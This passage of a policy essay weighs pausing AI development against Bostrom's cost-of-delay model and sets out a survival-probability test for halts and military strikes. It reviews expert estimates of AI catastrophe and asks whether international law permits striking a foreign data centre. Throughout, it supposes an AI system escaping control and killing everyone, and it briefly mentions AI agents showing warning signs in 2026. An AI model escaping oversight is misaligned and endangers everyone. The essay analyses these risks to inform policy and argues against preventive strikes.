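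The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller does not need China's agreement. The United States would prepare to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI infrastructure sturdier. It would also develop countermeasures against new weapons that a rival's AI made possible, so that the rival had less to gain from attacking. This could work if countermeasures keep up with AI, as Fearon expects. But they would have to work against weapons that nobody has seen yet, and China might mistake some of them for preparations to attack.

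Both strategies are better suited to preventing a war than a loss of control. Mazarr includes research on alignment and control in resilience, but neither he nor Frelinger and Mueller would limit how fast companies develop more powerful systems. If a company in either country lost control of a system it had trained, a promise not to attack data centres would not stop that system.

### The cost of delay

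About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease and reverse ageing, so delaying it means accepting deaths it might have prevented. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody at once, building it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on *x* would fall to 33%.

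The 97% figure is easy to misread, because it is no reason to build superintelligence now rather than later. As Bostrom notes, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually. He therefore also asks how long people should wait while researchers make it safer. Suppose that launching today would carry a risk *p*, and that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. It is worth waiting as long as the gain in safety outweighs the chance of dying in the meantime. The best wait, *t*, is

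*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105. Under the formula, a starting risk of 50% then justifies waiting 9.4 years and launching even though the risk would still be about 19%. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 3%.

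*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeats the calculation with different assumptions about what people value. These are the best waits when research removes 10% of the risk each year:

| What people value | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
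| The same, but life after superintelligence is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same again, but each added year matters less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He would therefore move quickly towards AGI and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a rival catches up, though he thinks today's leads last only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors. He worries more about a strict worldwide ban, because it could become permanent and enforcing it could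 lead towards totalitarian rule.

The calculation leaves out everyone who has not been born yet, so if superintelligence killed everybody, the loss would include the people who died but not their possible descendants. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom showed that when future generations are counted too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and says the new paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

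The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate. He argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and worries that politicians or AI executives will take the numbers literally. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. The last row of the table allows for some caution of this kind, which lengthens the waits by less than two years. But it covers only people's caution about their own lives, and many also care whether humanity continues after they die. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

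Consent would be hard to interpret, though, because different people would benefit from different launch dates. Bostrom observes that someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor an earlier launch.

The model also uses too high a death rate for a short delay. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly one in 130 of the people alive. If the death rate stayed at that level, the 9.4-year wait would become about 20 years. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right wait on Bostrom's other assumptions is probably between 9.4 and 20 years. Better medicine would lengthen it further. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might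 make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years.

His argument is therefore a better objection to a permanent ban than to a pause of ten or twenty years. It also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

Nora Belrose warned in a 2023 debate about "hardware overhang", the stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use when a pause ended, that chips would keep improving during the pause. By her figures, a six-month pause would increase the computing power that the same money buys by only about 15%, so her objection applies to long pauses.

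The argument has since expanded to cover algorithms as well as chips. If the compute needed for a given level of capability kept falling threefold each year, three years of better algorithms would build up a 27-fold gain, more than the 16-fold gain from ten years of better chips. Bostrom still lists both kinds of overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He suggests that, in the worst case, a pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a superintelligence, and then nobody could control who built one.

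The jump would happen only if chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody could use them to train the most powerful models. That seems doubtful over a long period, because chip companies would have less reason to invest and researchers could not test their ideas on the largest systems. PauseAI says there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, but it would still pause research on both chips and algorithms, and admits that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce. The disagreement is now mostly about whether governments could maintain all these limits and then lift them gradually.

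Banning the use of AI while research continued would be riskier. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that investors could keep funding more powerful systems while working to overturn the ban. If they succeeded, society would face those systems all at once, without having adapted to weaker ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual adaptation is least able to handle that situation.

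### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures could do harm by working for a while. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. With it she would climb higher before falling, so the kind thing to do is refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has four premises:

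1. AI will at some point fail badly, for instance by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument partly as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

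An optimist would deny that a bad failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some. Another reply is that people can limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues think this would rarely be enough against a very powerful system, but they accept that some measures might be worthwhile even though they let AI become more powerful, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell.

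The third premise has some support. Sterri and Skjelbred note that the methods developers use to align AI have arguably been crucial to making it useful enough to sell, and the revenue pays for more powerful models. The second premise is weaker, because an early failure makes the world safer only if people respond by stopping or changing course. A climber who climbs just as high the day after a fall has not been saved by it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that refusing the chalk would be right on every climb, but this assumes that AI cannot become much more powerful without safety measures.

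In a separate paper with the philosopher Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne suggest allowing some accidents and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is right to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. The plan would also need an accident frightening enough to change policy but small enough to survive, and there may be no such accident before a catastrophe.

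Even if all four premises are true, they count only against measures that let development continue, such as the safeguards in an if-then commitment. A halt would be more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

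## Does acting early raise the chance of survival?

The climber who asks for chalk may be safer without it, and an early halt or an act of sabotage could also leave people in more danger than before. Whether it does depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts.
- *e* is the share of that danger that the action removes.
- *c* is the chance that the action itself causes an equally bad catastrophe, such as a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers.

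If nobody acts, the chance of survival is 1 − *p*. If somebody acts, humanity has to survive both the action and the danger that remains. The chance of surviving the action is 1 − *c*, and the remaining danger is *p* − *ep*, so the overall chance of survival is (1 − *c*)(1 − *p* + *ep*). Acting helps only if this is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that

*c* < *ep* / (1 − *p* + *ep*)

The table gives the highest acceptable value of *c*.

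| Share of the danger removed | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| *e* = 0.3 | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| *e* = 0.6 | 6% | 38% | 84% |

The limit rises steeply with *p*. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely should accept up to a 47% chance of causing one to remove only a tenth of the danger. A high enough estimate of *p* would therefore justify almost anything that helps a little, including a serious risk of nuclear war. But if an action makes AI more dangerous, for example by driving projects into hiding, *e* is negative and no value of *c* is low enough to justify it.

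This makes errors in *p* dangerous. Suppose a government believes that *p* is 0.9 when it is 0.1, and takes an action with *e* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5. The government thinks it has raised the chance of survival from 10% to 18.5%, but it has cut the chance from 90% to 46.5%. The opposite error can also be deadly. If a government believes that *p* is 0.1 when it is 0.9, it would refuse an action with *e* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1 that would have raised the chance of survival from 10% to about 33%.

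### When the action does less harm than extinction

Most harms that people fear from intervention are smaller than extinction. If an action might cause a harm that is a fraction *h* as bad as the catastrophe, the limit on *c* is divided by *h*. For a war one tenth as bad as extinction, the limit at *p* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.3 rises from about 3% to 32%. At *p* = 0.5, the action would be worthwhile even if it were certain to cause the war.

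Choosing *h* is the difficult part. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a tenth as bad as extinction if only the people alive today counted. If future generations counted too, and civilisation recovered, *h* would be far smaller. A permanent world tyranny would kill fewer people than the war, but some people would consider it nearly as bad as extinction. Two governments that agreed about every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to act.

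The same test applies to losses that are certain, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have cured. At *p* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.3, a halt with no other risk would be worthwhile if those losses were less than about 3% of what extinction would destroy.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known estimates of *p* come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some answers were very high. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the answers predate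 that summer's hacking incidents.

The researchers' estimates varied widely around the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. For an action with *e* = 0.3, someone who gives 1% should accept a *c* of at most 0.3%, while someone who gives 25% should accept up to 9%. Hanania's advice to trust experts when they agree doesn't apply here because these researchers disagree.

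In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert thought such a catastrophe about five times as likely with rapid progress in AI by 2030 as with slow progress.

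| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of human power | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| The same panel, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar, if AI development is "unimpeded" | Between 40% and 60% |

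The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The people who chose to attend were probably more worried than most, and the word "unimpeded" may also have raised their answers.

Individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who like LeCun won a Turing Award for work on deep learning, said 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He was speaking for himself, not the company, and considered the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

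In a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the chance of extinction was about one half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers were overrepresented. The AI Impacts survey probably has the opposite bias, since AI companies now publish less at the venues it sampled.

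### Why the estimates do not settle the question

Most of these surveys asked how likely a catastrophe is. The answers are not estimates of *p*, because they include whatever respondents expect governments to do about the danger. One of Hanania's readers makes this point about optimistic forecasts, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did expect smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a very large one. Suppose a researcher thinks the danger is 40% if nobody acts, and sees an even chance that governments will halve it. She would answer 30%. A government that used her answer as *p* would underestimate the danger she sees if nobody acts, and might do nothing because of a forecast that already allowed for government action.

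*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about both situations over three rounds. It covered smaller catastrophes, such as those causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts thought 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, compared with five if they adopted practical safeguards. This suggests they think moderate measures would help, but the study gives no value of *e* for a halt or a strike.

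The wording of a question also changes the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Scher and colleagues cite the 38% figure. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be open to automation until 2098. These forecasts differ by 56 years even though the questions are similar, so researchers probably do not have a precise figure for extinction in mind either.

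A more basic problem is that nobody can check the figures. Engineers can check their estimates of how often bridges collapse against thousands of real bridges. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe is a different kind of number. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that past events are too unlike human extinction by AI to supply a frequency, and that no theory is good enough to supply a probability instead. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. But a prediction that AI will never cause a catastrophe is just as hard to test in time to act on it.

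*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey question. The models' answers are poor independent evidence, because developers train models on human writing, which presumably includes earlier surveys and the debate about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these figures are a weak basis for policy, but governments cannot avoid relying on some view of *p*. If a government refuses an action with *e* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.01 because it thinks the action would lower the chance of survival, it is implicitly assuming that *p* is below about 3.3%.

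One alternative is to use a range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the share of the possibilities that the evidence supports, and Plausibility is the share it does not rule out. Suppose one side of a die shows a star, two sides certainly do not, and nobody has seen the other three. The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. Further evidence would narrow the gap.

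A range for *p* can be enough to decide whether to act. If the evidence showed only that *p* was between 1% and 25%, and *e* was 0.3, an action with a *c* of 0.2% would help anywhere in that range, and one with a *c* of 10% would do harm. The decision would depend on the value of *p* only if *c* was between about 0.3% and 9%. The *c* of a company's pause might well be below 0.3%. That of a strike on a nuclear power might be above 9%, although estimates of *c* for such a strike are no more reliable than those of *p*.

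### Whether to wait for a warning

The test so far compares acting now with never acting. A government can also wait and act only if a warning appears.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is real and, if so, it will kill everyone unless somebody acts. Acting halves the risk from that danger but has a 5% chance of causing an equal catastrophe. The chance of survival is 80% if nobody ever acts, and 0.95 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5), or 85.5%, if a government acts now.

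Now suppose the government waits, there are no false alarms, and *w* is the chance that a warning comes in time if the danger is real. If the danger is not real, the government never acts and everyone survives. If it is real and the warning comes, the chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.5. The overall chance of survival is 0.80 + 0.095*w*, which is higher than 0.855 only if *w* is more than about 58%.

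Waiting is much harder to justify if late action is less effective. If late action removes only 30% of the danger, waiting requires *w* to be above 96%. The strongest argument for building an off switch early is that preparation could make late action more effective. If it raised the effectiveness from 30% to 50%, waiting could be justified with far less reliable warnings. False alarms raise the required *w*. If late action removes half the danger but a harmless AI sets off a false alarm a quarter of the time, *w* has to be above 68%.

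The danger of the action itself, *c*, matters even more. Waiting is better only if *w* is above 92% when *c* is 1%, but the threshold falls to 11% when *c* is 10%. Governments should therefore take fairly safe steps early and usually wait for a warning before taking very dangerous ones.

Nobody knows what *w* is. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. That figure isn't an estimate of *w*, because such an event could happen even if AI never threatened human survival, and it could also come too late. A warning counts only if people heed it, and OpenAI's staff let their agents continue after the first warning signs in 2026. The example also assumes that the danger is either real or not, and that a warning can reveal which. According to Bates in *Dissolving AI Risk*, the best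 early way to tell safer futures from more dangerous ones is the chance that alignment turns out to be easy. If researchers could soon learn how likely that is, there would be more reason to wait.

### Option value and irreversibility

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, after learning more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained its importance in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company cut down an ancient forest. If it preserves the forest now, it can still allow logging next year, but if the company cuts the forest down, nobody can restore it. The government should require more than a small expected profit before it allows logging, because logging also destroys the chance to use what it learns later.

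In the example above, the option to wait for a perfectly reliable warning would raise the chance of survival to 0.895, four percentage points higher than acting now. If the warning could never come in time, the option would add nothing.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about option value favours delaying both the most dangerous AI training and the most dangerous attempts to prevent it, because either could do irreversible harm. People can build a superintelligence later, but they could not undo the escape of one. A botched intervention can also be irreversible. Nobody can undo a nuclear war, an authority with enough power to enforce a worldwide halt might refuse to give that power up, and a bombed government might never again trust an offer to negotiate.

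It also favours whatever improves later decisions, such as inspections and alignment research. FAS advises governments to ask whether they can collect evidence faster. The harm done by a reversible pause depends partly on how long it lasts, because ending the pause does not bring back people who died waiting for better medicine.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some critics think this kind of reasoning gives too much weight to remote possibilities. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet in exchange for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

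A 10% chance of a catastrophe is not tiny, so the comparison fails against anyone who accepts the median survey answer. It works better against someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but wants drastic action because extinction would be so bad. When the action could cause an equal catastrophe, the test already covers this case, because the loss is the same on both sides and its size makes no difference. If *p* is one in a million and *e* is 0.3, *c* must be below about three in ten million, and nobody could show that a military strike was that safe.

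The problem returns when the action can cause only harms smaller than extinction. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, more than are alive today. By this reasoning, even a war that killed billions might be justified if civilisation recovered.

A government that ignored every probability below, say, one in 10,000 would avoid this conclusion, but it would also ignore a thousand independent dangers that each had a one in 20,000 chance of ending civilisation, a total risk of nearly 5%. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that any rule must let tiny chances of huge gains outweigh nearly everything else, sometimes reject an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or rank options inconsistently.

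Nobody can measure the effect of a policy on extinction risk to within one in a million, so a government that claimed to have reduced the risk by that much could easily have increased it. This is a good practical reason not to start a war based on a very small *p* multiplied by a very large population, but it is not an objection to the 3% or 23% limits in the first table.

### Effects nobody can foresee

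Another objection is that the long-run effects of any intervention are unknowable. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagines an ancient bandit who spares a pregnant woman, unable to know that Adolf Hitler will be among her distant descendants. A halt to AI would change which people met, what scientists studied and which governments survived, and those changes would spread for centuries. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of advanced AI, let alone give each a probability.

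Hilary Greaves offers a partial reply in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might leaving the stranger on the pavement. Since there is no reason to expect one more than the other, these possibilities cancel out. Greaves thinks cases with specific reasons on both sides are harder. A halt might lead the great powers to cooperate, or to conceal their research. It might prevent terrorists from using AI to design a pandemic, or leave the world without an AI-designed vaccine for a natural one. These effects do not cancel out, and nobody has a good way to add them up.

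Supporters of early action can answer that extinction's lasting effect is more predictable than that of most events, because there would be no later human history to weaken or obscure it. But this shows only that extinction would end the human future. Under the test, every future in which people survive counts as equally good, so someone who expected a halt to lead to centuries of oppression could accept every figure in the first table and still oppose the halt.

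Letting AI development continue would also have unforeseeable effects, so such effects are not a reason to do nothing. They are a better reason to prefer a pause to an irreversible strike, because governments could lift the pause if unexpected effects appeared.

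## How close and how certain must a danger be?

Comparing survival chances gives the same result whether a catastrophe is due next week or in ten years. Lawyers and moral philosophers mostly think the timing matters, and that it also matters whether the people an intervention would hurt have done anything wrong.

Suppose a company is training a powerful AI system in a civilian data centre and will finish in three months. It sincerely believes the system is safe. Experts advising a foreign government think there is a 10% chance that the system will escape control and kill everyone. The company refuses to stop, and its own government will not force it to. The foreign government has to decide whether it may stop the training itself, and by what means.

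### The *Caroline* and the UN Charter

Lawyers usually begin with the British raid on the *Caroline*, an American steamship, in December 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada, many of them Americans, had seized an island in the Niagara River and were attacking the Canadian mainland from it. The *Caroline* brought them men and supplies from New York State. By the time the local British commander was ready to destroy the ship, it had returned to the American shore. His men attacked anyway, killed two people, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, as Timothy Kearley recounts in *Raising the Caroline*.

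Britain called the raid self-defence. In 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. Lawyers still use the first condition as a test of imminence and the second as a test of proportionality.

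Kearley argues that Webster never meant this as a rule for all self-defence. At the time, a state needed no legal excuse to start a war. Webster was writing about force inside a country that was at peace and, in his view, had broken no obligation to the attacker. On this reading the test fits the data centre fairly well, because the danger on the Niagara also came from private people whose government had failed to restrain them. But the *Caroline* was already supplying men who were attacking Canada, whereas the company has attacked nobody and three months leaves plenty of time for deliberation.

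The UN Charter of 1945 is stricter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with only two exceptions, which Hugh Beach sets out in *Just War and the Responsibility to Protect* (2005). The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A government could break Article 2(4) with a threat alone, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. This is a problem for MAIM and for any plan to threaten a country that has not joined a treaty.

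Taken literally, Article 51 requires a state to wait until somebody attacks it. The Court has never settled whether a state may respond to an attack that is only imminent, and Chatham House (2005) notes that it expressly left the question open in a 1986 case. Many lawyers accept such a right but demand strong evidence. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, the state must be virtually certain that an attack is coming, and of when, where and from whom it will come. The foreign government knows who is training the system and where, but not whether the system will ever harm anyone.

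### The last chance to act

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government argued that the traditional idea of imminence was out of date. An army preparing to invade is easy to see, but a terrorist group or hostile state could hide a nuclear or biological weapon and use it without warning. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". The administration was prepared to act even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. The strategy called this preemption, but Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* observed that the administration had widened the word to include preventive war.

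Applied to AI, this doctrine could justify almost anything, because no threat is greater than extinction. The chapter promises better intelligence and measured force, but it sets no standard of evidence. The following year, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The size of a possible harm is a good reason to investigate it and to accept somewhat weaker proof, but it does not make the harm more likely or the response safer.

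A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General answered the doctrine in *A More Secure World* (United Nations, 2004). It accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the threat is not imminent, the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise force even against a distant danger. If the Council refuses, the panel wrote, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to consider force again. The panel thought it too dangerous to let states decide for themselves, because allowing one state to act this way would mean allowing every state to do so.

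The phrase "by definition" is the weak point. A harm usually happens soon after the last chance to prevent it, but with AI the gap may be long. The company's system might do nothing harmful for two years after training. Yet if the company sells copies to thousands of customers in the first week, the last good chance to stop the system is in the next three months.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor who teaches at West Point, has proposed a test for when a state may strike first. As he restates it in *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), a state may do so if its enemy is able to attack, intends to attack, and the last chance for an effective defence is about to pass. Where the harm could be catastrophic, Schmitt would tolerate more uncertainty about capability and intent. But he insists that no state may use force solely because another is about to acquire a threatening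 capability, unless the Security Council has authorised it.

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, rejects the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states that have claimed such a right: the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has 120 members, has repeatedly opposed any widening of Article 51. Heller also thinks the test is too easy to stretch. Schmitt required the enemy to have the capability already when he criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but when he discussed Israel's attack on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025, he accepted that it might be enough if the enemy was likely to acquire the capability soon. Heller asks whether "soon" means a week, a month or a year.

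The data centre meets Schmitt's third condition, which is why the test appeals to people who worry about AI. The first condition is doubtful because the system does not exist yet, and the second fails because the company does not intend to attack anyone. A supporter of intervention could answer that the finished system might have hostile goals of its own, but that is a prediction about something nobody has built yet. The foreign government therefore has no right to strike under even the most permissive of the serious legal tests for self-defence.

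### Whether training could be an armed attack

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. It also found that international law limits how many weapons a state may have only through rules that state has accepted. Training a commercial AI system can hardly be an armed attack if building an arsenal is not.

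In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Asaf Lubin (2025) argues that the rules on military force have a gap. They cover how wars begin and how armies fight them, but largely ignore what states develop in peacetime, even though those choices can shape a later war. This is a good argument for new rules on dangerous technology, but it does not show that the existing rules allow anyone to bomb a laboratory.

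A trained system could do something that counts as an armed attack. Schmitt notes that some states would now treat a cyber operation with nationwide economic consequences as one. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid for a week, that country would have a plausible claim to self-defence, although lawyers would argue about whether it could attack the state where the developer was based. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small to qualify. However, a right to self-defence that begins only after the first serious failure would be useless if there were no recovering from that failure.

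The legal case for preemption is easier to make when the threat is deliberate. Suppose a government announced that it was training a system to disable its rival's nuclear forces and would use it as soon as it worked. In the final days of training, the rival could make a respectable case for acting first under Schmitt's test. The law is therefore more permissive towards a state that fears conquest than towards one that fears an accident, even if the accident would kill far more people.

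A state that takes measures short of force may have another defence, called necessity. It may break some of its legal obligations if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, though necessity can never excuse aggression. Hungary relied on this defence after it abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because of the environmental damage it feared. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that a peril could be imminent however far off it was, provided that it was already certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because the damage was too uncertain, and a 10% danger would presumably fail for the same reason. But if experts came to agree that a particular kind of training would end in disaster, a state might use necessity to justify breaking a trade agreement to cut off the supply of chips, even if the disaster was years away.

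A treaty could change the legal position of the states that signed it. According to Scher and colleagues, MIRI's draft specifies when members may use force, partly to prevent misunderstanding about the consequences of building superintelligence and partly to prevent abuse. Members would also agree not to obstruct reasonable action by the others. A government that signed would arguably have consented in advance to an attack on an illegal data centre in its territory, while one that didn't sign would not have. Lawyers might still dispute how far a signatory's consent can go, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

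Even a state with a lawful reason to fight is limited in what it may attack. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concludes that Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres were probably war crimes. A legal analysis by Just Security notes that data centres matter to both civilian life and modern warfare. The data centre in the example might also run hospital records and bank payments, in which case attackers would have to count the harm to patients and customers as well as to the people inside.

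### Hostile intent and general rules

Michael Walzer finds Webster's test too strict in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern book on the ethics of war. He thinks it would allow a state little more than throwing up its arms at the last moment. In his view a state may strike first when it faces a sufficient threat, which has three parts:

1. The enemy has shown a clear intention to do harm.
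2. It is preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger.
3. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had closed an important strait to Israeli ships and moved its army to the border. Walzer thinks Israel was justified in fearing an attack, even though Egypt may not have planned to invade. He does not think a state may go to war merely because a rival is growing stronger.

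The data centre may satisfy the second and third conditions, since training continues and delay makes it harder to stop. It fails the first because the company doesn't intend to harm anyone, but it is less clear that intent should matter here than between armies. If engineers could see cracks spreading through a dam just across the border, the people downstream would surely be entitled to act before it burst, even if its owner sincerely believed it was sound. An enemy's intentions matter in war partly because they are the best evidence that an attack is coming, and the cracks are similar evidence that the dam will fail. Nobody can yet inspect a half-trained AI system and find such evidence.

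In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban argues that a general rule allowing attacks on states that might become dangerous would make war much more common. Rivals often have some reason to fear each other's future strength, so each would have grounds to attack and, knowing that the other did too, a further reason to go first. States also tend to misjudge their enemies, and a looser rule would let them act on their mistakes more often. Luban would make an exception only for a state that is militaristic, has a violent ideology and a record of violence, and is building up the means to attack.

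The rule would cover far too many AI projects. If any government could bomb a data centre because its own experts saw a 10% risk, China could claim the right to bomb American companies and the United States could claim the right to bomb Chinese ones. The median AI researcher puts the chance of disaster from AI as a whole at about 10%, so a government could easily find experts willing to give that figure for a leading project. Luban's exception would not help, because the company running the project has no record of violence.

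A supporter of intervention could propose a narrower rule, perhaps one that covers only dangers to humanity's survival and requires outside experts to confirm them. Luban's own exception shows that a rule can cover some dangers without covering all of them. But a narrow rule restrains states only if someone other than the attacker decides when it applies.

### Harming people who have done no wrong

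Jeff McMahan's objection concerns the people the attack would kill. On his view, a person loses the right not to be attacked only by being responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Soldiers in an invading army usually meet this condition. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan points out that most victims of a preventive war do not, because the wrong that is supposed to justify killing them has not happened and might never happen. Leaders who are already plotting an unjust war may have lost this right, but that is harder to say of an ordinary soldier in his barracks.

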